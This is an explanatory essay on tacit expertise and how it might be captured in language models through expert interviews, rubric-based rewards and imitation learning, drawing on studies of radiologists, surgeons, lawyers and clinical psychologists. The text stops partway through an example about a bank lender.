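# Tacit expertise, language models and the training of junior professionals

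## What tacit expertise is and how people have acquired it

Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Codified knowledge is what people have written down, in sources such as textbooks, manuals and procedures. Skilled occupations need both, and novices have usually picked up the tacit part by working for years beside people who had it. Developers and employers are now trying to get experts' judgement into large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and juniors ask these models what they would once have asked a colleague.

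Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, have both sorts of knowledge. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists and breast physicians 200 images for half a second each and asked them to score each image from 0 (confident that the breast was normal) to 100 (confident that it was abnormal). Experts normally search an image for several seconds before deciding. Even so, given a random pair of mammograms, one with cancer and one normal, the typical reader would score the one with cancer higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some images showed no visible sign of cancer but came from earlier screenings of women who later developed it. For these images the figure was about 55.5%, a small effect, though 20 of the 23 readers did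 better than chance.

The readers could say little about what they knew. In earlier experiments that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists who could recognise abnormal images at a glance did no better than chance when they had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, found that this result understated what radiologists knew, because many of the marks counted as misses still showed a rough sense of where the mass was. Even so, a rough sense of location did not give colleagues a reason they could check.

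A trainee can learn the codified part of the job from a document. The standard BI-RADS scale, for instance, grades findings from 0 to 6 and determines the patient's next step. No manual contains the half-second impression, but people do acquire it, since untrained viewers in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* did no better than chance on the same task, even with unlimited time.

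### Polanyi: knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher and summarised it as "We can know more than we can tell." *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of medical students, who struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on many smaller clues without attending to them, and may be unable to identify those clues afterwards. Focusing on the clues can even disrupt the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about fingers and freezes.

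Polanyi argued that teaching a skill does not show that the teacher can put it into words, because the pupil has to discover by effort what the teacher could not say, and then cannot say it either. Rules help less than people might expect. Physics gives a rule for balancing on a bicycle, which is to steer into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Even a driving manual becomes useful only as the driver turns it into habit. Polanyi concluded that written knowledge always rests on some tacit grasp of how to apply it.

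A physicist can state the bicycle rule even though the cyclist cannot. So when an expert cannot explain a skill, someone else might still be able to work it out by studying the expert.

### Collins's three kinds

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. He adds that the three mostly occur together and feel alike to the people involved, which is why earlier writers treated them as one.

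Relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or because the expert does not realise that the novice lacks it. Collins found it in the early 1970s among scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser and needed contact with people who already knew how. Data can capture this kind of knowledge well if someone asks the right question or records the right conversation.

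*Diagnosing intuition* describes a family doctor who took a call about a three-year-old with diarrhoea and odd behaviour, left a morning clinic to visit at once, and found meningococcal meningitis. "I knew the family well," the doctor explained. A record of that call would include two vague symptoms and a home visit, but not what the doctor knew about the child's mother, perhaps that she never rang without cause. A model that learned from the record alone would have no basis for judging the call urgent.

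Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collins thinks it can be explained in principle, but that people cannot compute the physics fast enough to use the explanation. Measurements such as video, force readings or eye movements capture this kind of knowledge better than words do. The radiologist's glance is probably somatic too, since it depends on a trained visual system. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects Collins's optimism. It argues that the obstacle is the structure of such knowledge rather than its bulk, so better recording and faster computers would never turn it into written rules.

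Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it by taking part. In a summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference, balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, and riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge. Collins's own example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baking, but deciding how far a loaf may deviate and still pass depends on what people accept as good bread. Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit, "as far as we can foresee". A dataset could at best record a community's standards at the time it was collected.

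Collins accepts that language models complicate that verdict. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) points out that older AI programs got their rules from outside a community, through interviews with its members, whereas a language model learns from the community's own language, which is closer to how a newcomer joins. Talk also conveys much of a practice, so someone who talks with specialists for long enough can pass for one in a test.

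*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) traces some expert judgements to conversation inside closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. In one example, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One respondent called it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations ran in a closed circle, and they considered attacks on relativity out of date. Some of this knowledge looks relational, since anyone could tell a newcomer that a journal does not count, and a laboratory could record its meetings. It is harder to write down exactly when citations become too incestuous.

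Stephen Turner doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he objected that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, and nothing that belongs to the group itself. If Turner is right, individuals who learned from one another each hold part of the knowledge, and the obstacle to recording it may be the effort required.

### Polanyi's paradox

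Economists, most prominently David Autor of MIT, have used Polanyi's observation to explain which tasks computers can automate. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, describes "Polanyi's paradox" as the problem that people perform many tasks whose rules they cannot state, while a conventional program works only if a programmer specifies every step, branch and exception. Computers therefore took over much office work that follows set procedures, and people continued to do work such as choosing a cancer patient's treatment or drafting a legal brief. Attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to interview experts and program their answers met the same problem. By making information easier to obtain, computers also raised the value of the judgement they could not supply.

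Learning from examples avoids this obstacle because nobody has to state the rule. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) collected scores that 13 readers gave to 4,191 mammogram images after a half-second look. They averaged the scores and described each image by 130 computed measures of brightness and texture. Without any explanation from the readers, they then trained a classifier to tell the quarter of images with the highest scores from the quarter with the lowest. Given one image from each group, it would rank them correctly about 79% of the time. The test was fairly easy because it left out the middle half of the images, and the classifier, which was not a language model, predicted the experts' impression rather than the cancer.

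Ide and Talamàs (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI stores something like tacit knowledge in its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in a form that machines can copy but people cannot read. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can turn experts' recorded behaviour back into steps for novices.

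Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* takes the opposite view, that someone must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can use it. The mammogram classifier shows that this is wrong as a general statement. It is closer to true of language models, which learn mostly from text and can't learn a skill that leaves no trace in any record.

### From junior to senior

People have passed expertise on without solving any of these puzzles. Autor observes that professionals develop judgement through years of supervised practice much like an apprenticeship, though few white-collar occupations call it that. They usually start with routine tasks. A junior lawyer reads the documents for a deal, a junior analyst builds the spreadsheet, and a trainee radiologist drafts a report. A senior colleague checks and corrects the work. Between tasks, the junior watches how the senior handles clients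 and which papers the senior reads or discards. The junior takes on more responsibility case by case, eventually signing off work alone and correcting other people's.

Routine work supplies many cases. The 12 readers whom Carrigan and colleagues tested had 22 years' experience on average, and 11 of them read more than 3,000 cases a year. Correction brings out relational knowledge, because the senior learns from a junior's mistake what nobody had thought to explain. By watching the senior, the junior can also pick up things that neither of them could name. Polanyi wrote that the apprentice picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself", in a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. However, experience alone guarantees little. Siviengphanom and colleagues chose their 13 readers for unusually reliable first impressions, and neither years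 of experience nor weekly caseload explained that advantage.

Firms have reasons besides training to give juniors routine work. In Ide and Talamàs's economic model, less knowledgeable people handle ordinary problems and pass up only those they cannot solve, which saves the experts' time for exceptions. This explains why juniors get the document review. But because the model treats each person's knowledge as given, it leaves out how years of document review help juniors become seniors. That omission matters if software takes over the low-paid work that juniors do in return for training.

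### Four routes into a language model

A language model has no such career. Knowledge enters it by four routes, and they differ in what an expert has to provide.

Language models are first trained on general text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the standard procedure, pre-training, in which the model estimates, at each point in an enormous body of writing, which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Without experts doing anything special, the model learns a large amount of codified knowledge, and whatever tacit knowledge has left a pattern in what people write.

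Developers then train the model on demonstration data, which are records of experts doing the work. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common form, in which each example contains a question, an expert's written reasoning and the final answer. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the model now learns to predict what an expert would produce, so the method is called imitation learning. Polanyi's difficulty arises again here, because the written reasoning is the expert's account of the decision, and the expert may have decided on other grounds.

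In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the score is often just right or wrong. For open-ended work developers can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that experts write. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares methods including one in which a second language model judges whether each answer meets such a checklist. Experts now set a standard instead of demonstrating the work, and the model may find ways of meeting it that no expert demonstrated. Experts can give a score without explaining it, as the mammogram readers showed, but writing a rubric again requires them to state their reasons.

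Developers combine these methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, first trained it on a small set of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it again on the best of its own answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

The remaining route leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, software supplies documents that the model reads along with the request. *Anything2Skill* (2026) separates source passages, which give facts for the task at hand, from reusable written procedures, which explain how to do it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), such procedures raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, though the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the set-up. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive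 documentation.

Software sometimes produces better procedures than people do. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 45.5% for an agent without procedures, 56.4% with procedures that people had curated, and 60.7% with procedures that software had refined by itself. The human-curated procedures still did better in finance, science and cybersecurity, with 7 to 14 tasks in each field. Procedures from either source convey only what a person or program has managed to write down.

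A model could acquire a senior's judgement in any of these ways without the junior learning it. A trainee who saw the mammogram classifier's score beside every image might rely on it for years without learning to judge the images unaided. We therefore need to ask both whether a language model acquires the senior's judgement and whether the junior then learns it from the model.

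## Getting experts to put their judgement into words

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to put specialists' expertise into computers by building expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from large sets of if-then rules. A knowledge engineer would interview a specialist, write the answers down as rules, run the program on test cases and go back to the specialist whenever it got one wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's founders, called the slowest part of this work the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Computers could apply rules far faster than anyone could get them out of the specialist. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) describes early expert systems as effective in narrow fields but brittle, expensive to maintain and dependent on experts' continuous help.

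Language models remove one part of the bottleneck. They can use an expert's answer in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate it into formal logic, but the expert still has to come up with the answer.

### What surgeons leave out

Psychologists use a family of methods called cognitive task analysis to find out how skilled people make decisions. An analyst usually starts by reading the written material and watching or filming an expert at work. In the interviews that follow, the analyst goes through the task step by step and asks about what observation cannot show. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, for example, has interviewers ask surgeons for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, errors they have made or seen, and the skills each step requires. The analyst then turns the answers into a list of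 actions and decisions.

Researchers can use such a list to count what experts omit when they explain the same task unprompted. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega, the educational researcher Richard Clark and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior residents. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst then reviewed the films, interviewed each surgeon and compiled one list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions (the paper gives their number as both 14 and 16). The decisions included how hard one can push the scope without causing harm. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons covered while teaching.

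| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. With years of practice, the steps blend together and no longer need conscious attention, so the surgeon can't recall them when describing the procedure. The gap between the first two columns matters for a beginner because a resident who hears "pass through the splenic flexure", a sharp bend in the colon, knows what to do next but may have no idea how to do it.

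The same three surgeons supplied the list, so the percentages compare what they said while teaching with what they could say under questioning, and anything they never mentioned does not count as an omission. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly addressed this problem by having three more surgeons help build the reference list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and the list had 46 items. While teaching, the three original surgeons left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In their interviews they described an average of 20 of the 46 items unprompted. The analyst's prompts brought out another 11, which left 15 that the average surgeon never mentioned.

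These are small studies of two physical procedures, and lawyers or accountants, whose work is largely in words, might leave out less. The evidence is clearer on how much effort the process takes. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. The surgical framework typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months.

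Experts may also explain a decision wrongly. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* says that clinical teachers recall about 30% of their automated decisions, and warns that they may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. For anyone building a model, a false reason is worse than a missing step, because they may notice the missing step when the model fails without it, but a plausible false reason looks the same as a true one.

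### Interviewing experts for a language model

Employers wanted to record their workers' unwritten methods long before they had computers. In *Training AI models might be the chance for a workplace power play*, O'Connor recalls how Frederick Winslow Taylor, an early management consultant, sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. Today, such efforts often start with an engineer who is about to retire.

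Cervera's design for such a system is intended for the energy industry. An interviewer takes an engineer through representative scenarios in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and also records the engineer thinking aloud while solving real or simulated problems. Software transcribes the recordings, and a language model picks out factual claims, decision criteria, warning signs and lessons learned. The engineer checks each item before it goes into a database, which stores it with a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a junior types a question, the software finds the stored items closest in meaning, and a language model writes an answer from them and cites them.

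Cervera has published no results, only targets, including an accuracy above 85%. In the main test, the original expert would rate a sample of the system's answers. The expert would probably notice distortions, but would be much less likely to notice omissions, having left those things out in the first place. In *Retaining explicit and implicit knowledge with RAG-enhanced Generative AI*, Miliaev, Hinkelmann and Eisenbart (2026) built a system from debriefing interviews in the purchasing department of a large European engineering company. Workshop participants judged it effective, which is encouraging, but their judgement is also a poor way to detect omissions.

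A system at Siemens has better evidence behind it. The company's simulation software searches for good engineering designs, such as a part that is both light and strong, and engineers need charts to make sense of the results. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed one expert in the software and one in data visualisation. The software expert's basic rule was to check first whether the search had settled or was still finding better designs, and the researchers turned rules like this into program code. They wrote guidelines from the visualisation expert, such as using dashed lines for variables that had not settled and putting no more than two variables on a history plot, into the model's standing instructions.

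Across five engineering scenarios, twelve evaluators compared the system with a language model that could look up documents but had no expert rules. Output with the experts' rules averaged 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.85 without them. That is a large gain for two interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each, although the researchers also drew on internal company material.

The expert stated the visualisation guidelines in a single interview, although Ulan uulu and colleagues call them tacit. The paper also reports that both experts "articulated clear, actionable rules". In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, which had gone unsaid because nobody had asked. The experiment is good evidence that firms have plenty of such knowledge. It did not test whether the two experts also knew things about charts that they could not state.

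### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Writing a rubric is easier for an expert than explaining a decision, because the expert only has to list what a good answer would contain, without describing how to arrive at one.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, and each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Criteria weighted 8 or more cover things an answer fails without, and those weighted 1 to 3 cover welcome extras. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Every criterion must test one thing, have a true-or-false answer and contain all the information needed to apply it. Other developers have similar rules. In *LexRubric*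 (2026), three legal experts work on each question in separate rounds, for $44 to $74 each.

Experts agree more readily on whether these criteria are valid than on whether an answer meets them. When independent experts reviewed the finished *PRBench* rubrics, agreement that the criteria were valid was 93.9%. They reviewed only criteria that had already been written, so this figure doesn't measure whether any were missing. Pairs of experts also graded models' answers to 101 of the tasks. Their agreement on whether an answer met a criterion was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 0.605 against the same experts. A model can therefore grade about as consistently as another expert, which makes it possible to grade the huge number of answers that training requires.

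The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, an OpenAI test made up of 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a model as well as to test it. In the simplest version of their method, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of them all:

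reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's figures properly, but then recommends the full 780, meets one essential and one important criterion.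 This dangerous answer still gets 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32.

During training, the model generates 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that the judge scores above the group's average. Over thousands of questions, this moves the model towards whatever the rubrics reward. A quality that no criterion mentions has no direct effect on the score.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using expert input by testing models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, and one trained on the clinicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training on rubrics that another model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well, at 35.9%, but the score was only 32.0% when that model had no reference answer. For the rubric-trained models, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark, which generally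 worked better than adding up fixed weights.

The comparison favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench scores answers by rubric. Still, it suggests that in medicine an expert can contribute a good answer and let a model write the list of criteria. This may be harder in law. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that such results come from fields with unusually clean reference answers, whereas experienced lawyers may disagree about the best answer.

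### A perfect score for bad advice

Suppose a law firm wants to train a model to review contracts. The client is a small manufacturer, and a much larger customer has offered it a five-year supply contract. A lawyer writes a rubric with five points, worth 20 each. The review should

- identify the clause that makes the client's liability unlimited,
- explain the penalties for late delivery,
- point out that the customer can cancel at 30 days' notice,
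- notice that the contract renews automatically, and
- propose new wording for each of these clauses.

The model's review does all five and scores 100. A partner at the firm reads the same contract and sees that the client would have to borrow heavily to build a production line for this one customer, who could then leave within a month. The customer will never give up its right to cancel, so new wording will not help and the client should not sign.

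The partner puts this in a short letter that mentions the liability clause, the penalties and the right to cancel, but not renewal or new wording. The letter scores 60 under the rubric. If both texts were among the model's attempts during training, the review would get a reward of 1.0 and the letter 0.6, and training would push the model towards the review and away from the advice the client needed.

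Every item on the list is correct, and an independent reviewer would probably have approved them all. But the partner's conclusion depends on how several clauses combine with the client's finances, and the rubric breaks the contract into points that a grader can check one at a time. The lawyer could have written "advises the client not to sign" as a criterion, but only after reaching that conclusion.

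Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge better without a list of criteria. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess them. For some tasks a lawyer scored the answers against an existing expert rubric, and for others the lawyer compared answers in pairs and chose the better one. The choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was much wider when many lawyers' judgements were pooled. The correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. On about three-quarters of the rubrics' individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same marks. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring took 4.7.

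The experiment shows that a respectable expert rubric can fail to separate better work from worse, but it is only weak evidence that the lawyers were using tacit knowledge that the rubrics had missed. Better answers were usually longer, and in a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the choices' advantage over guessing. (Length may be partly a sign of quality, since careful legal work covers more exceptions.) The advantage of choosing over scoring was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have had the most tacit knowledge.

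### Labels without the way of working

Many earlier medical AI tools learned from a single label for each image, which holds even less information than a rubric. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of observation in 2019, when the radiology department of a major US hospital was evaluating five of these tools. They were image classifiers, several generations behind current models, and could not keep learning after they were installed. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age, assessed mammograms and breast ultrasounds, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency.

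All five tools had impressive published results. The bone-age tool, for instance, had a reported score of 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, none met expectations. A manager looking at the brain-tumour tool's output said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it."

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing experts' know-what, the answers they give, from their know-how, the way they reach those answers. The tools had learned from the answers. A radiologist reading a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier ones, and the department regarded failing to do so as malpractice. But the experts who labelled images for the mammogram tool had looked only at the current image, so that people and software would have the same evidence. The ultrasound tool used two cropped pictures and had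 no other information about the patient.

The managers then began to doubt the labels. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one said. Specialists had several standards for drawing the edge of a brain tumour, which gave different outlines. Radiologists estimating bone age disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. For the chest tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" to suit their own purposes.

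This doubt also applies to the hospital's trials. Staff judged the tools largely against the readings of one or two of their own radiologists, so a mismatch could have been the radiologist's mistake. The published results for the two breast tools, however, were based at least partly on biopsies rather than on opinion alone. The hospital still went ahead with three of the five tools. It wanted the chest tool to move urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists would still read every image. It also considered its existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that almost anything would be an improvement.

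Rubrics improve on such labels because they record some of the reasons for a judgement as well as the verdict. They do not remove the disagreement between experts, however. A model trained on one expert's criteria learns that expert's side of any dispute, and one trained on criteria from several experts may learn a compromise that none of them would defend.

### Revising the rubric after each failure

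A defender of rubrics can reply that the list of criteria doesn't have to be right the first time. In the contract example, the partner could not have written down everything that might matter, but could tell at once that the 100-point review was bad advice. The firm can add a sixth criterion, "advises the client not to sign", and make it worth 100 points. The review then scores 100 out of 200, and the partner's letter scores 160.

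That fixes the rubric for one contract. After many such failures, the lawyers may notice a pattern and write a more general criterion, for example that a review must ask whether the client could survive losing the customer. Each rubric is incomplete, but together they could get steadily closer to the partner's judgement. Seniors learn from juniors' mistakes in much the same way. The interviews with surgeons also support the idea. A bad answer is a very specific prompt, and prompts brought out items that the surgeons had omitted when talking freely.

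AI developers already get experts to put their judgement into words. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their inner experience, using a method that depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. The developers began by imitating transcripts of expert interviews and then built in the method's principles. They replayed old interviews to compare the model's next move with the human interviewer's, and had the method's founder review its transcripts and correct misunderstandings. They finished with trial interviews. The process turned unstated judgement into criteria that anyone can inspect and score. The developers could also ask the method's founder to settle what counted as doing it properly, an advantage most professions lack.

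Revision works only if an expert looks at the answers that score well. A firm that investigates only low scores would never have read the contract review. Writing the criterion is difficult too. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference to the trained model's score, perhaps because a model had written them and failed to predict the mistakes that mattered. Experts who have seen the mistakes should write better criteria, though the study did not test that.

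The hardest case is an expert who knows an answer is wrong but cannot say why. The expert can still choose between two answers, and Yang and colleagues cite recent work that derives criteria from such choices. These criteria are a model's guess at what the expert preferred, so someone has to check that they don't simply favour longer answers.

Revision probably recovers much of what experts could have said but didn't. Nobody has shown that it eventually captures all of an expert's judgement, and since experts agree at only 0.589 on whether an answer meets a criterion, it is not obvious whose judgement that would be. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s also went back to their specialists after every failure, and still ran into the bottleneck. Their successors can write corrections in plain English and find failures more easily, because a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon.

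All of this still relies on experts' accounts of their work, which Oderinwale, in *Automation's Appetite for Human Traces*, calls a "lossy reconstruction" of the judgement itself. The alternative is to record what experts do and have a model work out the reasons. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* reports an experiment in which the model's account was better than the experts' own.

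## Learning from records of what experts do

Imitation learning requires records of the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each one. A bank might supply loan applications with a senior lender's decisions, and a law firm might supply draft contracts with a partner's changes. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the expert's action more probable. After many thousands of such pairs, the model responds to whatever features of a situation went with each action, without anyone having to state a rule.

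In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −log p(a₁ | s₁; θ) − log p(a₂ | s₂; θ) − … − log p(aₙ | sₙ; θ)

Here s is a situation, a is what the expert did in it, n is the number of such pairs, and p(a | s; θ) is the probability the model gave that action. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the cases where the model gave the expert's action a low probability. For a language model, the situation is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

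The formula does not measure whether the expert was right. Even so, a copy can do better than the expert, as psychologists found more than fifty years ago.

### Why a copy can beat its source

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic rather than neurotic the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

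When Goldberg checked the psychologists and the formulas against the real diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. The gain was small but consistent. A typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and a typical formula's had 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

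Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. The formula keeps a psychologist's usual policy and drops the variation. An equation from earlier research on judgement shows what the copy gains and what it loses:

accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

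For the typical psychologist, G, the agreement between the psychologist's weights and the best possible weights, was 0.68. Rₑ, which measures how well the best weights predict the diagnosis, was 0.46. Multiplying the two gives the formula's 0.31. Rₛ, which measures how closely the psychologist sticks to the formula, was 0.77, and multiplying by it reduces the 0.31 to 0.24. The psychologist's departures from the formula then add back almost 0.05, because C, which measures how far they go in the right direction, was 0.08.

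So the psychologists knew something the formula left out. They believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent, and they seem to have been slightly right. The formula still did better because their inconsistency hurt their diagnoses more than this knowledge helped. A modern neural network can represent such patterns, and could in principle keep both the policy and the extra 0.05.

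Later reviews support the basic result. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The copy was more accurate than the person in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was only 0.03 for experts, compared with 0.12 for novices, as one would expect if experts are more consistent. But that difference did not appear in all of the analyses, and the range of uncertainty for experts alone included zero. Most of the studies also used written case descriptions, so the judges had no information that the formula lacked. This made it easier for the formula to beat them than it would be in an office or a hospital.

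Combining several experts' answers removes more error than copying one expert. Suppose that three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Goldberg's data show the same effect: the average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35 and beat the typical formula.

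Training a model on many people's decisions can have the effect of such a vote without anyone arranging it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. A model that chose each move as often as the players would have did not outperform them, and Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no such model can. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. But at a temperature close to zero, the models nearly always played their most probable move, and those trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500.

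The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Weak players blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the sound move can still be the most common one. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that better players' moves vary less, and found less variety in that model's training games. They also point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond human experts. (Chess programs that learn from winning and losing, rather than from people, passed the best human players long ago.)

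A year later, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on language in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about it and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts got over 80% of the facts right. For any given question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

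Real experts' mistakes are rarely so independent. Abreu and colleagues note that people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer is the misconception. A model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know, because lawyers then supply most of the text about law. It might also combine facts known to different experts and reach a conclusion that none of them had. But it cannot remove an error that all its sources make. If the three experts in the example were wrong about the same 30% of questions, their majority would be right only 70% of the time. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, found a similar limit in a theoretical model of hiring. An algorithm that learns from past decisions can correct recruiters' bias only if those decisions were noisy enough that some disfavoured candidates got through. If recruiters were consistently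 biased, the algorithm would preserve the bias or make it worse.

### A phone call that is not in the file

Suppose a bank trains a model on a senior lender's past decisions, including those on 100 applications that were identical on paper, with the same income, debts and payment history. The lender phoned every applicant before deciding, then approved 60 and declined 40 based on how the calls sounded. One applicant was vague about where the money would go, and another seemed to be reading out someone else's answers.

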